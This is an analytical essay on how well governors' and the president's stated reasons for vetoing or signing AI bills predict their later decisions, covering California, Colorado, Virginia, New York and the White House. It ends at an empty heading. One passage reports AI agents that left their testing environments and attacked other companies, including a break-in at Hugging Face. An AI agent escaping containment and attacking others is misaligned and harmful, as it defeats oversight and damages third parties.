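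Industry opposition explains these changes better than the veto message does. Audits, shutdown systems and liability cost the largest developers money, and several of them had fought SB 1047. The size threshold costs them nothing extra, and it exempts thousands of smaller companies, which keeps those companies from joining the opposition. Wiener kept the threshold and cut the duties, as a sponsor would if he wanted a signature and expected Newsom to listen to the industry.

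Newsom's veto message still helped predict his later actions in two ways. In it he asked for evidence, and on the day of the veto he announced that experts would help the state work out safeguards for frontier models. They published their report in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 that September. He also wrote that he was committed to finding a path forward "including legislation and regulation". A forecaster who thought the veto was simply a favor to the industry would have dismissed that commitment and put too low a probability on his signing any later bill.

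The expert report is hard to interpret because Newsom chose when to commission it and could decide when it had met his own objection. The experts did stress transparency, according to the order's recitals, so their advice may explain part of what SB 53 contains. But Wiener chose the text, and Newsom's signature proves only that he preferred SB 53 to no new law.

Newsom signed the bill even though it did not resolve his objection to the size threshold. Presidents who threatened vetoes likewise usually signed bills that gave them only part of what they had asked for. It would have been a mistake to assume Newsom would sign only if the threshold changed.

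### The 2026 order and the return of the kill switch

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to look again at two of the requirements in the bill he had vetoed. The Government Operations Agency had until November 16 to recommend changes to state law on four points:

- placing independent verifiers inside the labs of all large frontier developers to conduct regular audits;
- having independent verifiers check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file;
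- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with regular outside tests of whether it works;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

Newsom didn't ask about liability, the third requirement Wiener had dropped. The order also set no rules for companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that Newsom asked experts to consider the shutoff but did not require it.

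The order followed a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked other companies. Kuang describes Newsom's "change of tune" in response to public alarm. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the technology could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown and third-party monitoring. In the order, Newsom also cited the absence of federal action and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI.

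Someone who believed the 2024 message could say that Newsom had asked for evidence and the incidents supplied it, while a skeptic could say that alarmed voters and a likely presidential campaign had changed what was popular. The order does little to show which account is right, because the incidents and the public alarm came in the same weeks and some of the industry had stopped resisting audits. It does count against the message's sincerity in one respect, since Newsom had objected to a law that applied only to the largest models but again asked for rules on "large frontier developers".

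In 2024, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies before explaining why he would not sign SB 1047, a bill to regulate them. He opened the 2026 order with the same number, then wrote that California had proved growth and regulation compatible. A fact that a governor cites both when rejecting regulation and when defending it does not help a forecaster predict his next decision. The order's recitals describe the 2023 order, the expert group and SB 53, but leave out SB 1047.

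SB 53 had proved too narrow to cover the incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the case fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This explains the request for a wider definition, and it suggests that forecasters should expect governors to amend laws whose gaps have embarrassed them.

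A week before the order, Newsom signed two bills that *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as the base for it. SB 813 creates a framework for approving independent organizations that assess AI systems for risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither bill requires companies to hire these organizations or auditors. The order told the agency to publish its criteria for the verifiers by May 1, 2027, and to finish a first step on the auditors by December 1, 2027. Both dates fall after Newsom leaves office, so meeting them depends mostly on the next governor.

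Newsom received the recommendations on time or nearly so. On November 18, two days after they were due, his office published proposals that went beyond his request. The proposals, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Standards for all companies would finally address his 2024 complaint about small models. But a forecaster could credit that complaint with predicting the proposals only by ignoring the law he signed in between, and the proposals still need legislation.

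On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing for laws he believes could pass within months. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills from the recommendations. Newsom didn't name the lawmakers, but State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom would like a special session, which would let the laws take effect immediately. But a new Legislature takes office on December 7, and the decision will more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on".

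Newsom's promise of an order the following week is easy to score as a forecast. He can also predict the laws, but he will probably not be the one to sign them. Using his stated reasons to forecast those laws means assuming that Becerra shares them, and Becerra's own statement is better evidence of whether he does than anything Newsom wrote.

### Robot bosses and the unions' nine bills

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed McNerney's Senate Bill 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used to manage them and barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. Newsom wrote that he shared the concern behind the bill, but that it required notices even for harmless tools and restricted employers too broadly. He also wanted to see how well new rules from the state's privacy agency worked before legislating.

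A year later, he signed Senate Bill 947, the successor to the bill he had vetoed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an early version of a CalMatters story. Under SB 947, employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If they rely mainly on one, a person must back up the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's summary does not mention a general duty to notify workers about software, the part of SB 7 that Newsom had criticized most directly. In the Legislature, SB 947 also lost an appeals process, workers' right to sue to make an employer comply, and its coverage of contractors.

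Newsom gave two reasons in his veto message, that the bill was too broad and that it was premature. The first correctly suggested that he would sign a narrower version. But a forecaster who relied on the second would have expected another veto. Businesses did not have to comply with the main privacy rules on automated decisions until January 2027, so nobody could have judged by September 2026 how well those rules worked.

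Between the two decisions, unions warned Newsom that a second veto would hurt him politically. In February 2026, the president of the AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, came to Sacramento with California's labor leader, Lorena Gonzalez, and the heads of five state federations. According to CalMatters, the five came from states that are influential early in presidential primaries, such as Iowa, or want to be. The group told Newsom he had to address AI's effect on workers if he wanted to be president. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that the coalition also included union leaders from Nevada, who drew attention to his close relationships in Silicon Valley. Newsom's spokesperson replied that no state had a more comprehensive or pro-worker approach to AI.

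A forecaster who knew only that Newsom wanted to be president could have argued for either decision. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* notes that Meta, OpenAI and the investor Andreessen Horowitz had set up political committees to support pro-AI candidates. It also quotes Julie Salley, a consultant to a state Assembly committee, who said "I wouldn't want to be the governor who caused a recession" when considering a run for federal office.

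The campaign settled on nine bills, backed by the California Labor Federation, the Teamsters, the California Nurses Association and the unions for communications workers and actors. In September, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler wrote to Newsom that the bills were "a floor" for protecting workers. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven and vetoed two.

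| Bill | Subject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Human oversight of automated discipline and firing | Signed |
| SB 951 | Notice when AI causes mass layoffs | Signed |
| AB 1331 | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Signed |
| AB 1883 | Surveillance that infers emotions or collects brain data | Signed |
| AB 1979 | Health professionals' final say over AI in patient care | Signed |
| SB 903 | Replacing mental health workers with AI | Vetoed |
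| AB 2575 | Protecting health workers who refuse to follow an AI recommendation | Vetoed |

The other two signed bills were probably among those he approved earlier in September. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) lists laws from that month that stop administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI, require public school employees to be human, and require labels on AI-generated performers.

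The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory on the day of the signings, but Newsom vetoed two of the nine bills. That is 22 percent, about twice his veto rate for all bills in 2026. Nine bills with the average veto rate would have had two or more vetoes about 24 percent of the time, so the slate did no better than average and may have done a little worse. A forecaster who was certain that Newsom would sign all nine would have had a Brier score of 0.222 (lower is better). One who gave each bill a 90 percent chance, roughly the base rate, would have scored 0.188.

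This comparison is a little unfair to the campaign, which should be judged against what would have happened to these nine bills without it. Newsom had vetoed several union-backed AI bills in 2025, so the campaign probably helped, but it didn't give the unions control over individual decisions. He signed the rule that leaves health professionals with the final say and vetoed the one that would have protected them from retaliation for using it.

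SB 947 is the better test of how much business opposition matters to Newsom. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties, as it did SB 951, and he signed both. Anyone who thought he objected to SB 7 because business groups did would have expected a veto. Taking his stated objection to SB 7's breadth at face value would have led to the right prediction, but so would expecting him to seek union support.

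### Driverless trucks

The Teamsters had less success with trucks. In 2023 and 2024 the Legislature passed AB 316 and AB 2286, which would have required a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks. Newsom vetoed both. His main reason in 2023 was that the state's motor vehicle department already had legal authority to regulate the trucks. AB 2286 did not address that objection, so his stated reason predicted the second veto.

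Newsom's reputation as a friend of the technology industry also predicted the 2024 veto, as did the simple guess that a governor who has just rejected a bill will reject it again. The veto would have surprised only a forecaster who used the average signing rate and ignored the previous year's veto.

A third attempt, AB 33, failed in 2025, according to San Jose Inside. It was not among the six bills Newsom vetoed again that year, so it must have failed in the Legislature. The two earlier vetoes had presumably made legislators less willing to spend time on a third attempt, though some may have stopped supporting the idea for other reasons. The bill's failure is therefore not evidence of what Newsom would have done.

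Trucks would become a useful test if the motor vehicle department gave up its authority over them or the Legislature took it away, because Newsom's objection would no longer apply but the industry's interest would be the same. Neither had happened by the time he acted on his last bills.

### Children and chatbots

In October 2025, on the day he vetoed SB 7, Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that might, for example, encourage self-harm. He wrote that he supported the goal but that the restrictions were so broad they could amount to banning children from using the products. He promised to work on a 2026 bill that would let young people use AI safely, and he signed SB 243, a lighter law on companion chatbots.

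The other explanation for the veto was lobbying. Wong (2025), in the Los Angeles Times article *State Yields on AI Laws*, reported that technology companies had threatened to leave California unless its politicians backed down from restrictive AI rules. Activists said the tactic appeared to have worked, because politicians had weakened or dropped several proposals. If Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared losing companies, the promise of a 2026 bill was a polite way to end the discussion, and a forecaster should have expected little from it.

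On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology. The timing fits his promise, and a forecaster who had dismissed that promise would have done badly. How well the signing confirms his stated objection to AB 1064 depends on which bill counts as its successor. A law that lets minors use chatbots with safeguards would closely match his veto message. A law on phones or social media would keep the promise only in spirit. A law that brought back AB 1064's restrictions would be evidence against his stated reason, because he had called them too broad.

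The pressure on him had also changed, from companies threatening to leave in 2025 to public alarm about AI by September 2026. Protecting children was probably the easiest AI issue for a presidential candidate to support.

AB 1064 and SB 7 can also be used to test whether Newsom's reasons for rejecting one bill predict his decisions on later ones. In 2024, he objected that SB 1047 regulated large models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The 2025 bills directly regulated the use of AI to fire workers (SB 7) and to talk to vulnerable children (AB 1064), which are very clear examples of such uses. He vetoed both. His reasons were different and not absurd, but anyone who had read the 2024 message as a general promise to sign bills about risky uses would have predicted both decisions wrongly.

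### AI vetoes in 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed every prominent frontier-model safety bill that reached him. CalMatters names no such bill among his 2026 vetoes. Its end-of-session story on union-backed bills names two AI bills he vetoed, both about health care workers. His 120 vetoes that year may well include other, less noticed AI bills.

The answer also depends on what counts as AI safety. In the month that the governor signed laws on verifying AI models and on screening the customers of gene synthesis companies, he vetoed no bills on catastrophic risks from the most capable systems. Under a broader definition, he vetoed at least one AI safety bill that month, SB 903, which would have stopped employers from replacing mental health workers with AI. Its supporters could fairly call it a safety measure for patients.

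Newsom aimed his announcements that month at a national audience. In the press release about the last of these signings, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), he also announced an order declaring that artificial intelligence would be called "artificial intelligence" in California, and joked about the White House. Forecasters should treat reasons written for this audience with some care, because they are better evidence of how Newsom wanted to look beside Donald Trump than of which clause of a future bill he would refuse.

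### Scorecard

The table lists a verdict for each pair of decisions. "Incentive" means the pressure that reporters described at the time of the later decision.

| Veto and next decision | Stated reason | Incentive | Which predicted the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, then signed SB 53 | Right that he would sign after expert study, wrong about what the bill had to change | Right that he would sign a bill with lighter duties | Both on the signature, incentive on the content |
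| SB 1047, then the 2026 order | Right, if the incidents count as the evidence he wanted | Right | Both |
| SB 7, then signed SB 947 | Right about breadth, wrong about waiting for the privacy rules | Unions' pressure right, business opposition wrong | Both |
| AB 316, then vetoed AB 2286 | Right | Right | Both |
| AB 2286, then AB 33 | No decision | No decision | Neither tested |
| AB 1064, then signed 13 children's bills | Probably right | Public alarm right, companies' threats wrong | Both, provisionally |

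Four of these later decisions were on bills. Even if both methods count as right on all four, that is weak evidence for either, because a method that is right only 60 percent of the time would get all four right about 13 percent of the time. Newsom signs nearly nine in ten of the bills he receives, and always predicting a signature would have been right on three of the four. The two methods did better than that only on the truck bill, where almost anyone would have expected a second veto.

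The most contestable coding is SB 53. A coder who requires a successor bill to fix the stated defects would say the stated reason pointed to a veto, because the size threshold was still there, and would mark it wrong, but a coder who reads the veto message as a request for more evidence and lighter duties would mark it right. The coding of the children's bills could also change with the choice of successor, and that of SB 947 could change if the privacy rules are taken as Newsom's main point. Each of these choices can be made in good faith, so two careful coders could easily give the stated reasons two out of four or four out of four.

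The sample is also biased toward famous bills, and all of the decisions come from one governor whose ambitions were growing the whole time.

The incentive column has an unfair advantage because it was easy to fill in once the outcomes were known. When Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, the visible pressure came from companies threatening to leave the state. The unions did not hold their press conference until the following February. Someone forecasting from incentives at the time of the veto would probably have expected him to reject the next version too, but someone who had read only his complaint that the bill was too broad would have expected him to sign a narrower one.

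## Other executives on AI bills: Colorado, Virginia, New York and the White House

All of those decisions came from one governor. Among other executives, Colorado's governor signed an AI bill while asking legislators to rewrite it, Virginia's vetoed one in his final year in office, and New York's rewrote one before signing it. President Trump has objected to state AI laws as a group.

### Colorado: a signature with a request attached

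In May 2024 Colorado became the first state with a broad law on AI. Senate Bill 24-205 required companies to guard against discrimination when AI systems helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Its sponsor had drawn on a Connecticut bill that failed, reportedly because the Democratic governor there threatened to veto it. Some people at the Colorado Capitol expected Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, to do the same. But The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that Polis had already told journalists he felt comfortable with the bill because it would not take effect until February 2026, which left "ample time for any improvements". Polis signed it, so his statement was a better guide to his decision than technology companies' lobbying against the bill, which on its own would have suggested a veto.

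When Polis signed the bill, he sent legislators a letter saying he worried about its effect on the industry and about a "patchwork" of state rules. Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reports that he asked them to reconsider holding companies responsible for discrimination whether or not they intended it. His main request, quoted in Fortune (2024), was that they "significantly improve on this before it takes effect". That request can be treated as a prediction that the law would change before its effective date.

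Four weeks later, Polis went further in an open letter from the State of Colorado (2024). He, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the law, promised to work on five changes to it. Legislators replaced the law two years later with Senate Bill 26-189, so each promise can be checked against the new text.

| Promised in June 2024 | In the law Polis signed in May 2026 | Kept? |
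|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of AI to the most high-risk systems | Covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about a person, and leaves out routine software such as spell-checkers | Yes |
| Regulate developers, not the small companies that use their software | Developers supply documentation, but the companies using the tools must notify consumers and arrange human review | Mostly no |
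| Replace advance disclosure with enforcement after the fact | Drops risk assessments and notices to the attorney general, but consumers must still get a notice before a company uses the tool | Half |
| Send consumers' appeals to the attorney general | Consumers ask the company itself to reconsider | No |
| Consider other ways to welcome young companies | Gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 | Too vague to score |

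Polis signed anyway. The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026) quotes him calling the new law "a big step in the right direction". Polis's words, like Newsom's on the climate disclosure law, predicted the direction of the change but were a poor guide to its details.

The promises were a poor guide to timing too, even though the sponsor had signed them. Legislators considered changes in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August, which Polis had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that he also asked them to take up the AI law. They agreed only to delay it to June 30, 2026, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) wrote that they made no substantive changes. Suppose two forecasters had each given an 80 percent chance of a substantive rewrite, one by February 1, 2026, the law's original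 start date, and the other by the time Polis left office. The first would have had a Brier score of 0.64 and the second a score of 0.04.

After two years of stalemate, Rodriguez introduced the rewrite on May 1, 2026, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. By then, a task force that Polis convened had spent six months on a compromise, and the Colorado House Democrats credit the task force with many of the bill's provisions. The AI company xAI had also sued to block the old law, and the attorney general had agreed temporarily not to enforce it. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) adds that the rewrite left out a diversity provision that the federal Justice Department had challenged. The lawsuit can't explain why Polis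 asked for changes, since he did so long before anyone sued, but it may well explain why legislators finally agreed to them.

Of the signing messages so far, this one best predicted what followed, but Polis had a lot of control over the outcome. He was in office the whole time and could convene the task force and set the special session's agenda. Technology companies were also pushing in the same direction as his letter, so its accuracy as a prediction doesn't show that his concern was sincere.

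The next thing to forecast is enforcement, and Polis will have little to do with it because only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the court order in the xAI case also covers any replacement law, and bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. Companies' duties begin on January 1, 2027, but penalties could come much later. In October 2026 Weiser's department kept the January date in its draft rules but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. That is close to what Polis wanted in 2024, when he questioned liability regardless of intent. That statement isn't binding, however. Crenshaw (2026) complained about this for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the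 Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months in the rules.

Weiser won the election to succeed Polis (Paul 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx to become Colorado’s next governor*). He takes over on January 12, eleven days after the duties begin, and a new attorney general will inherit both the rules and the informal promise. Polis's letter gives little indication of what the new attorney general will do. The June 2024 letter is some evidence of how Weiser will treat future AI bills, because he signed it too. But he signed as an attorney general working with a governor who wanted changes, and he may have different views when the choice is his own.

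### Virginia: a veto from a governor on his way out

Virginia doesn't allow its governors two terms in a row, and Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, was in his last regular session when House Bill 2094 reached him in March 2025. Like Colorado's 2024 law, the bill would have imposed duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI. According to the Virginia Public Access Project, it had passed the Senate 21 to 19 and the House 52 to 46, far short of the votes needed to override a veto. Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, and the House sustained the veto nine days later.

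In his veto message, Virginia's governor objected to a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" and pointed to his own 2024 executive order on the government's use of AI (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*). He also argued that existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill was too rigid and especially hard on small firms, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). CIO Dive quotes his view that government should be a force that "enables and empowers innovators". He did not name an amendment that would satisfy him or a date when he would reconsider.

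A Virginia governor can send a bill back with a reenactment clause, so that it takes effect only if legislators pass it again the next year. Youngkin added this clause to several bills in spring 2025, including a bill on where to put data centers. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) counts 160 bills he tried to amend and 157 he vetoed. Because he vetoed HB 2094 outright, a forecaster can infer that he was not asking for a better version, which is not clear from the veto message.

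No successor bill could test whether Youngkin was sincere in his objection to HB 2094, but his other decisions from the same session offer a substitute. He objected to the cost to employers when he vetoed a higher minimum wage and mandatory sick leave, and he called a bill on workplace violence policies "duplicative and burdensome". His objection to HB 2094 was therefore one he also made to bills on other subjects. He did not veto House Bill 1642, which barred judges and other officials from relying on AI alone in decisions such as bail and sentencing. He sent it back with changes that kept the human decision-maker but removed a right to challenge the use of the tool. That bill put duties on the state and none on business, so his decision not to veto it fits his stated reason for vetoing HB 2094.

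He also once set a condition that a reader could have used to predict a later veto. In 2024 he responded to a bill on state contracts for small and minority-owned businesses by asking for a study. When legislators passed a similar bill in 2025, he vetoed it because, he wrote, it ignored every recommendation of the group that did the study.

Party loyalty would also explain the HB 2094 veto. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz saw the veto as consistent with the Trump administration's preference for less regulation. A Republican governor who sincerely disliked business mandates would have sent the same message as one who wanted to please the White House, and the difference stopped mattering when the governor left office in January 2026.

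Youngkin's successor, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger, had vetoed eight bills by mid-April 2026 and proposed changes to at least 180, according to Axios' *Spanberger charts moderate course in first Virginia session* (2026). That was about a twentieth of Youngkin's vetoes, though she may have vetoed more bills later. The two governors sent back similar numbers of bills for amendment. Vetoes fell mostly because she was dealing with legislators from her own party. For a forecaster, the drop still outweighs anything that could be learned from Youngkin's stated reasons.

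Yet Virginia didn't get strict AI rules in 2026. Cardinal News (2026) reports that a House committee postponed bills on chatbots and on insurers' use of AI until the following year because it feared losing more than $800 million in federal broadband money, which Trump had threatened to withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws. The committee's chairman, Cliff Hayes, required that a bill not conflict with the state's data protection law, that the budget cover any cost to taxpayers, and that the broadband money be safe. One sponsor, Senator Saddam Salim, called the federal order a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly. Spanberger signed an AI measure involving the legislature's technology commission (Williams Mullen, 2026), but the postponed bills never reached her.

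A forecaster looking at Virginia in 2027 should therefore start with Hayes's requirements, which people can check and Hayes can still enforce. The claim in Youngkin's message that existing law already covers discrimination by AI is still relevant, because Spanberger's lawyers could reach the same view, but his belief about the role of government stopped being relevant when he left office.

### New York: a bill rewritten before the signature

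New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025. Like California's SB 53, it regulates developers of the largest AI models. The bill didn't reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December, and her office negotiated with the sponsors in the meantime. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early the next year. Hochul signed on those terms on December 19, so the text she signed did not yet contain her revisions, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes.

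Governor Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill put "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). She called the agreed changes "certain clarifications", including a duty to publish safety frameworks that meet standard criteria.

Hochul's changes went well beyond "clarifications." City & State New York (2025) reports that she opened the talks with a complete rewrite, almost identical to California's SB 53, and that legislators won back only a handful of stronger provisions. If the lack of specificity had been her only objection, she could have asked for more precise versions of the duties already in the bill. Instead, she replaced them with the duties California had chosen after its own fight with the industry.

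Lobbying is one explanation for the law's final text. WAMC (2025) reports that industry lobbyists had pressed the governor to remove a provision from the original bill. On the day of the signing, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her for reducing the "patchwork" by aligning New York with California. A company that already complies with SB 53 can comply with a near copy of it at little extra cost. But a governor who cared only about consistent rules would have chosen the same text, so we can't infer her motive from it. As with SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, the industry's preferences predicted the content of the law better than the governor's stated reason did.

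Hochul's message was reliable about the next step because she had already taken most of it by making a deal whose terms both sides knew. But its wording would have led a forecaster who had only the message to expect much smaller changes. Eden expected the act to take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new duties.

Hochul's decisions on other bills show that her stated objection to a bill does little to predict what she will do with it. In the same week she signed a bill requiring government agencies to disclose more about their use of AI and rejected one on the privacy of health data. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes this as part of a long habit of steering between bills that labor groups back and bills that industry backs. In November 2026 she vetoed the AI accuracy warning bill because it covered every generative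 system. She had made nearly the same complaint about the RAISE Act a year earlier, but signed that bill after negotiations.

She could have offered the sponsors of the warning bill a chapter amendment that exempted fiction and satire, as she had offered new text on RAISE. Perhaps she did and they refused. If she didn't, that suggests her objection went beyond the missing exemptions, much as Youngkin's choice of a veto over a reenactment clause did. Forecasters should find out whether the governor's office sent the sponsors a draft before they study the wording of the veto closely.

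### The White House: one steady objection and one unsteady opinion

Trump's case against state AI laws has hardly changed in a year. On December 11, 2025 he signed an executive order that threatened states' broadband money and called for a national AI policy framework. It also told officials to set up a task force to sue states and to list state laws to challenge. The grounds for a challenge included interference with interstate commerce and rules that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". About four months later the administration sent Congress its recommendations for a law that would override "a patchwork of conflicting state laws".

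Most of what he announced in the order was soon followed by visible action. The Justice Department challenged the Colorado provision, legislators there left it out of the rewrite, and Virginia's committee shelved its bills before the federal government had withheld any money from the state over them. In July the administration was still targeting state laws. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although Polis had signed its repeal in May. Drafts take time, so the outdated reference may mean nothing, but it suggests that the laws named in a federal document are an unreliable guide to which states the administration will target next.

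An order like this makes forecasting easier than a veto message does, because the president was instructing people who work for him. Unlike the agencies in GAO's review of signing statements, these officials had no conflicting instructions from Congress. Progress was slower where Trump needed Congress. By early May no member had introduced a bill to enact the framework, though a House member and a senator were circulating or writing drafts.

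Trump's statements about the danger of AI were much less steady. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Less than three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Nobody could have predicted that from the September remark. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

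Someone who fully revised their forecast after each remark would have expected nothing in September, federal safety rules by early November, and nothing again two weeks later. The better forecast hardly changed, because he opposed binding rules throughout and varied only in how seriously he was willing to talk about the risk. The task force is consistent with both the talk and the opposition, since a president can use one to show concern without regulating any company.

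Trump's stated objection to state AI laws is that they create a patchwork, but one strict federal law would fix that as well as a lenient one. He opposes robust regulation of any kind, so he would presumably reject the strict law. The patchwork argument correctly predicts that he will support overriding state laws, but the November remark is more useful for predicting how strong a federal replacement he would accept.

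His condition about China doesn't help predict his decisions either. Almost any rule might slow American companies a little, and nobody has said how far behind is too far, so he could cite the condition to justify either signing or rejecting the same bill.

### Which justifications made the next move easier to see

| Case | Condition or step named | What followed | Did naming it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
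| Colorado, signing letters | Improve the law before it takes effect; five changes | Delay in 2025, replacement in 2026 | Yes on whether, much less on when and how |
| Virginia, veto message | None | The governor left, and a committee held back other AI bills over federal money | Nothing to test |
| New York, approval message | Changes already agreed with legislators | A rewrite modeled on California's law | Yes, though the message understated the changes |
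| White House, state laws | Lawsuits, funding limits, a national framework | A challenge to Colorado's law, shelved bills in Virginia, recommendations to Congress | Yes for steps officials could take alone |
| White House, AI risk | Not falling far behind China | A task force, and continued opposition to strong rules | No |

The justifications that named a checkable step predicted the next move better than those that didn't. Five rows can't establish much, particularly since the cases are famous and the Virginia message was never tested. The pattern is unsurprising, because executives name a step when they already mean to take it, but it is still useful to a forecaster.

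An executive's control over a step seems to matter as much as whether he named it. Trump's officials could file a lawsuit the week he asked for one, while Polis had to wait two years for legislators to act, even though they had partly agreed with him from the start. A forecaster could give a high probability to a promise the executive controls even with a short deadline, but to one that depends on legislators only with a long deadline.

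The word "patchwork" appears in nearly all of these cases, but it accompanied a different action each time. Polis used it when he signed a state law, and then asked for that law to be weakened. Tech:NYC used it to praise Hochul for passing a state law that matched an earlier one. Trump used it to argue against having separate state laws. Newsom had used it to veto a rule on speeding cars. Because the same reason can accompany a signature, a veto or a lawsuit, it does little to predict which will follow (its likelihood ratio is close to 1) unless the speaker also says what he wants done about the patchwork.

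## Identifying and measuring the incentives behind a decision

When executives use the same word to justify a signature, a veto and a lawsuit, a forecaster may learn more from the pressures on those executives than from the word. But a pressure improves a forecast only if the forecaster knows before the decision that it exists and which way it pushes. The unions' AI campaign, for example, began only after Newsom had vetoed SB 7.

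### Nine pressures and how to record them

| Pressure | What to record before the decision | What makes it hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Party control and override threshold | The governor's party's seats; votes for the bill against the votes an override needs | Legislators may have the votes and never use them, as in California |
| Time left in office | Days until the term ends; whether the governor may run again | A departing governor fears voters less but may care more about a legacy |
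| Ambition for higher office | A declared campaign, a fundraising committee, trips to early primary states | Different voters want opposite things |
| Budget | The deficit, the bill's estimated cost, and any money set aside for it | A deficit weighs on nearly every bill |
| Organized support and opposition | Groups that the legislature's bill analyses list on each side | A list doesn't show how hard each group is pushing |
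| Donations and lobbying | Campaign finance and lobbying reports | Reports arrive late and rarely give spending per bill |
| Polls | Questions about this bill, with their wording and date | Pollsters rarely ask about a state bill |
| Agency opposition | Public positions at hearings; in Washington, Statements of Administration Policy | The frankest advice is confidential |
| Recent events | News stories on the issue in a fixed period, such as the past 30 days | Alarm about an issue need not favor a particular bill |

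Lobbying reports can reveal hidden influence on a governor's decision, but in California the most relevant one comes out after he has made it. Companies that hire lobbyists must report every three months what they spent and which bills they lobbied on. The report for July to September, when the governor receives most of the year's bills, is due at the end of October. In an election year, that is a month after his deadline to act on them. The spring report is still useful because it shows which companies lobbied on a bill while legislators were working on it.

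A forecaster who lists ambition as an incentive must also name the audience the executive wants to please. Newsom's supposed audience could have been union members in early primary states or donors who feared for the technology industry. The way a governor presents a decision often identifies the audience, but only after the decision is made. Newsom held his first signing ceremony of September 2026 in front of the Golden Gate Bridge, for the 13 bills on children and technology (CalMatters). The ceremony showed which bills he wanted people to notice, but he had already decided to sign them.

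Time left in office can also push a policymaker either way. In the fall of 2026, Newsom said he would keep working with legislative leaders in his last months to help prevent a full policy reset under his successor, according to CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026). A forecaster who recorded that statement in October would have expected something like the AI proposals he published in November.

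### What makes governors veto

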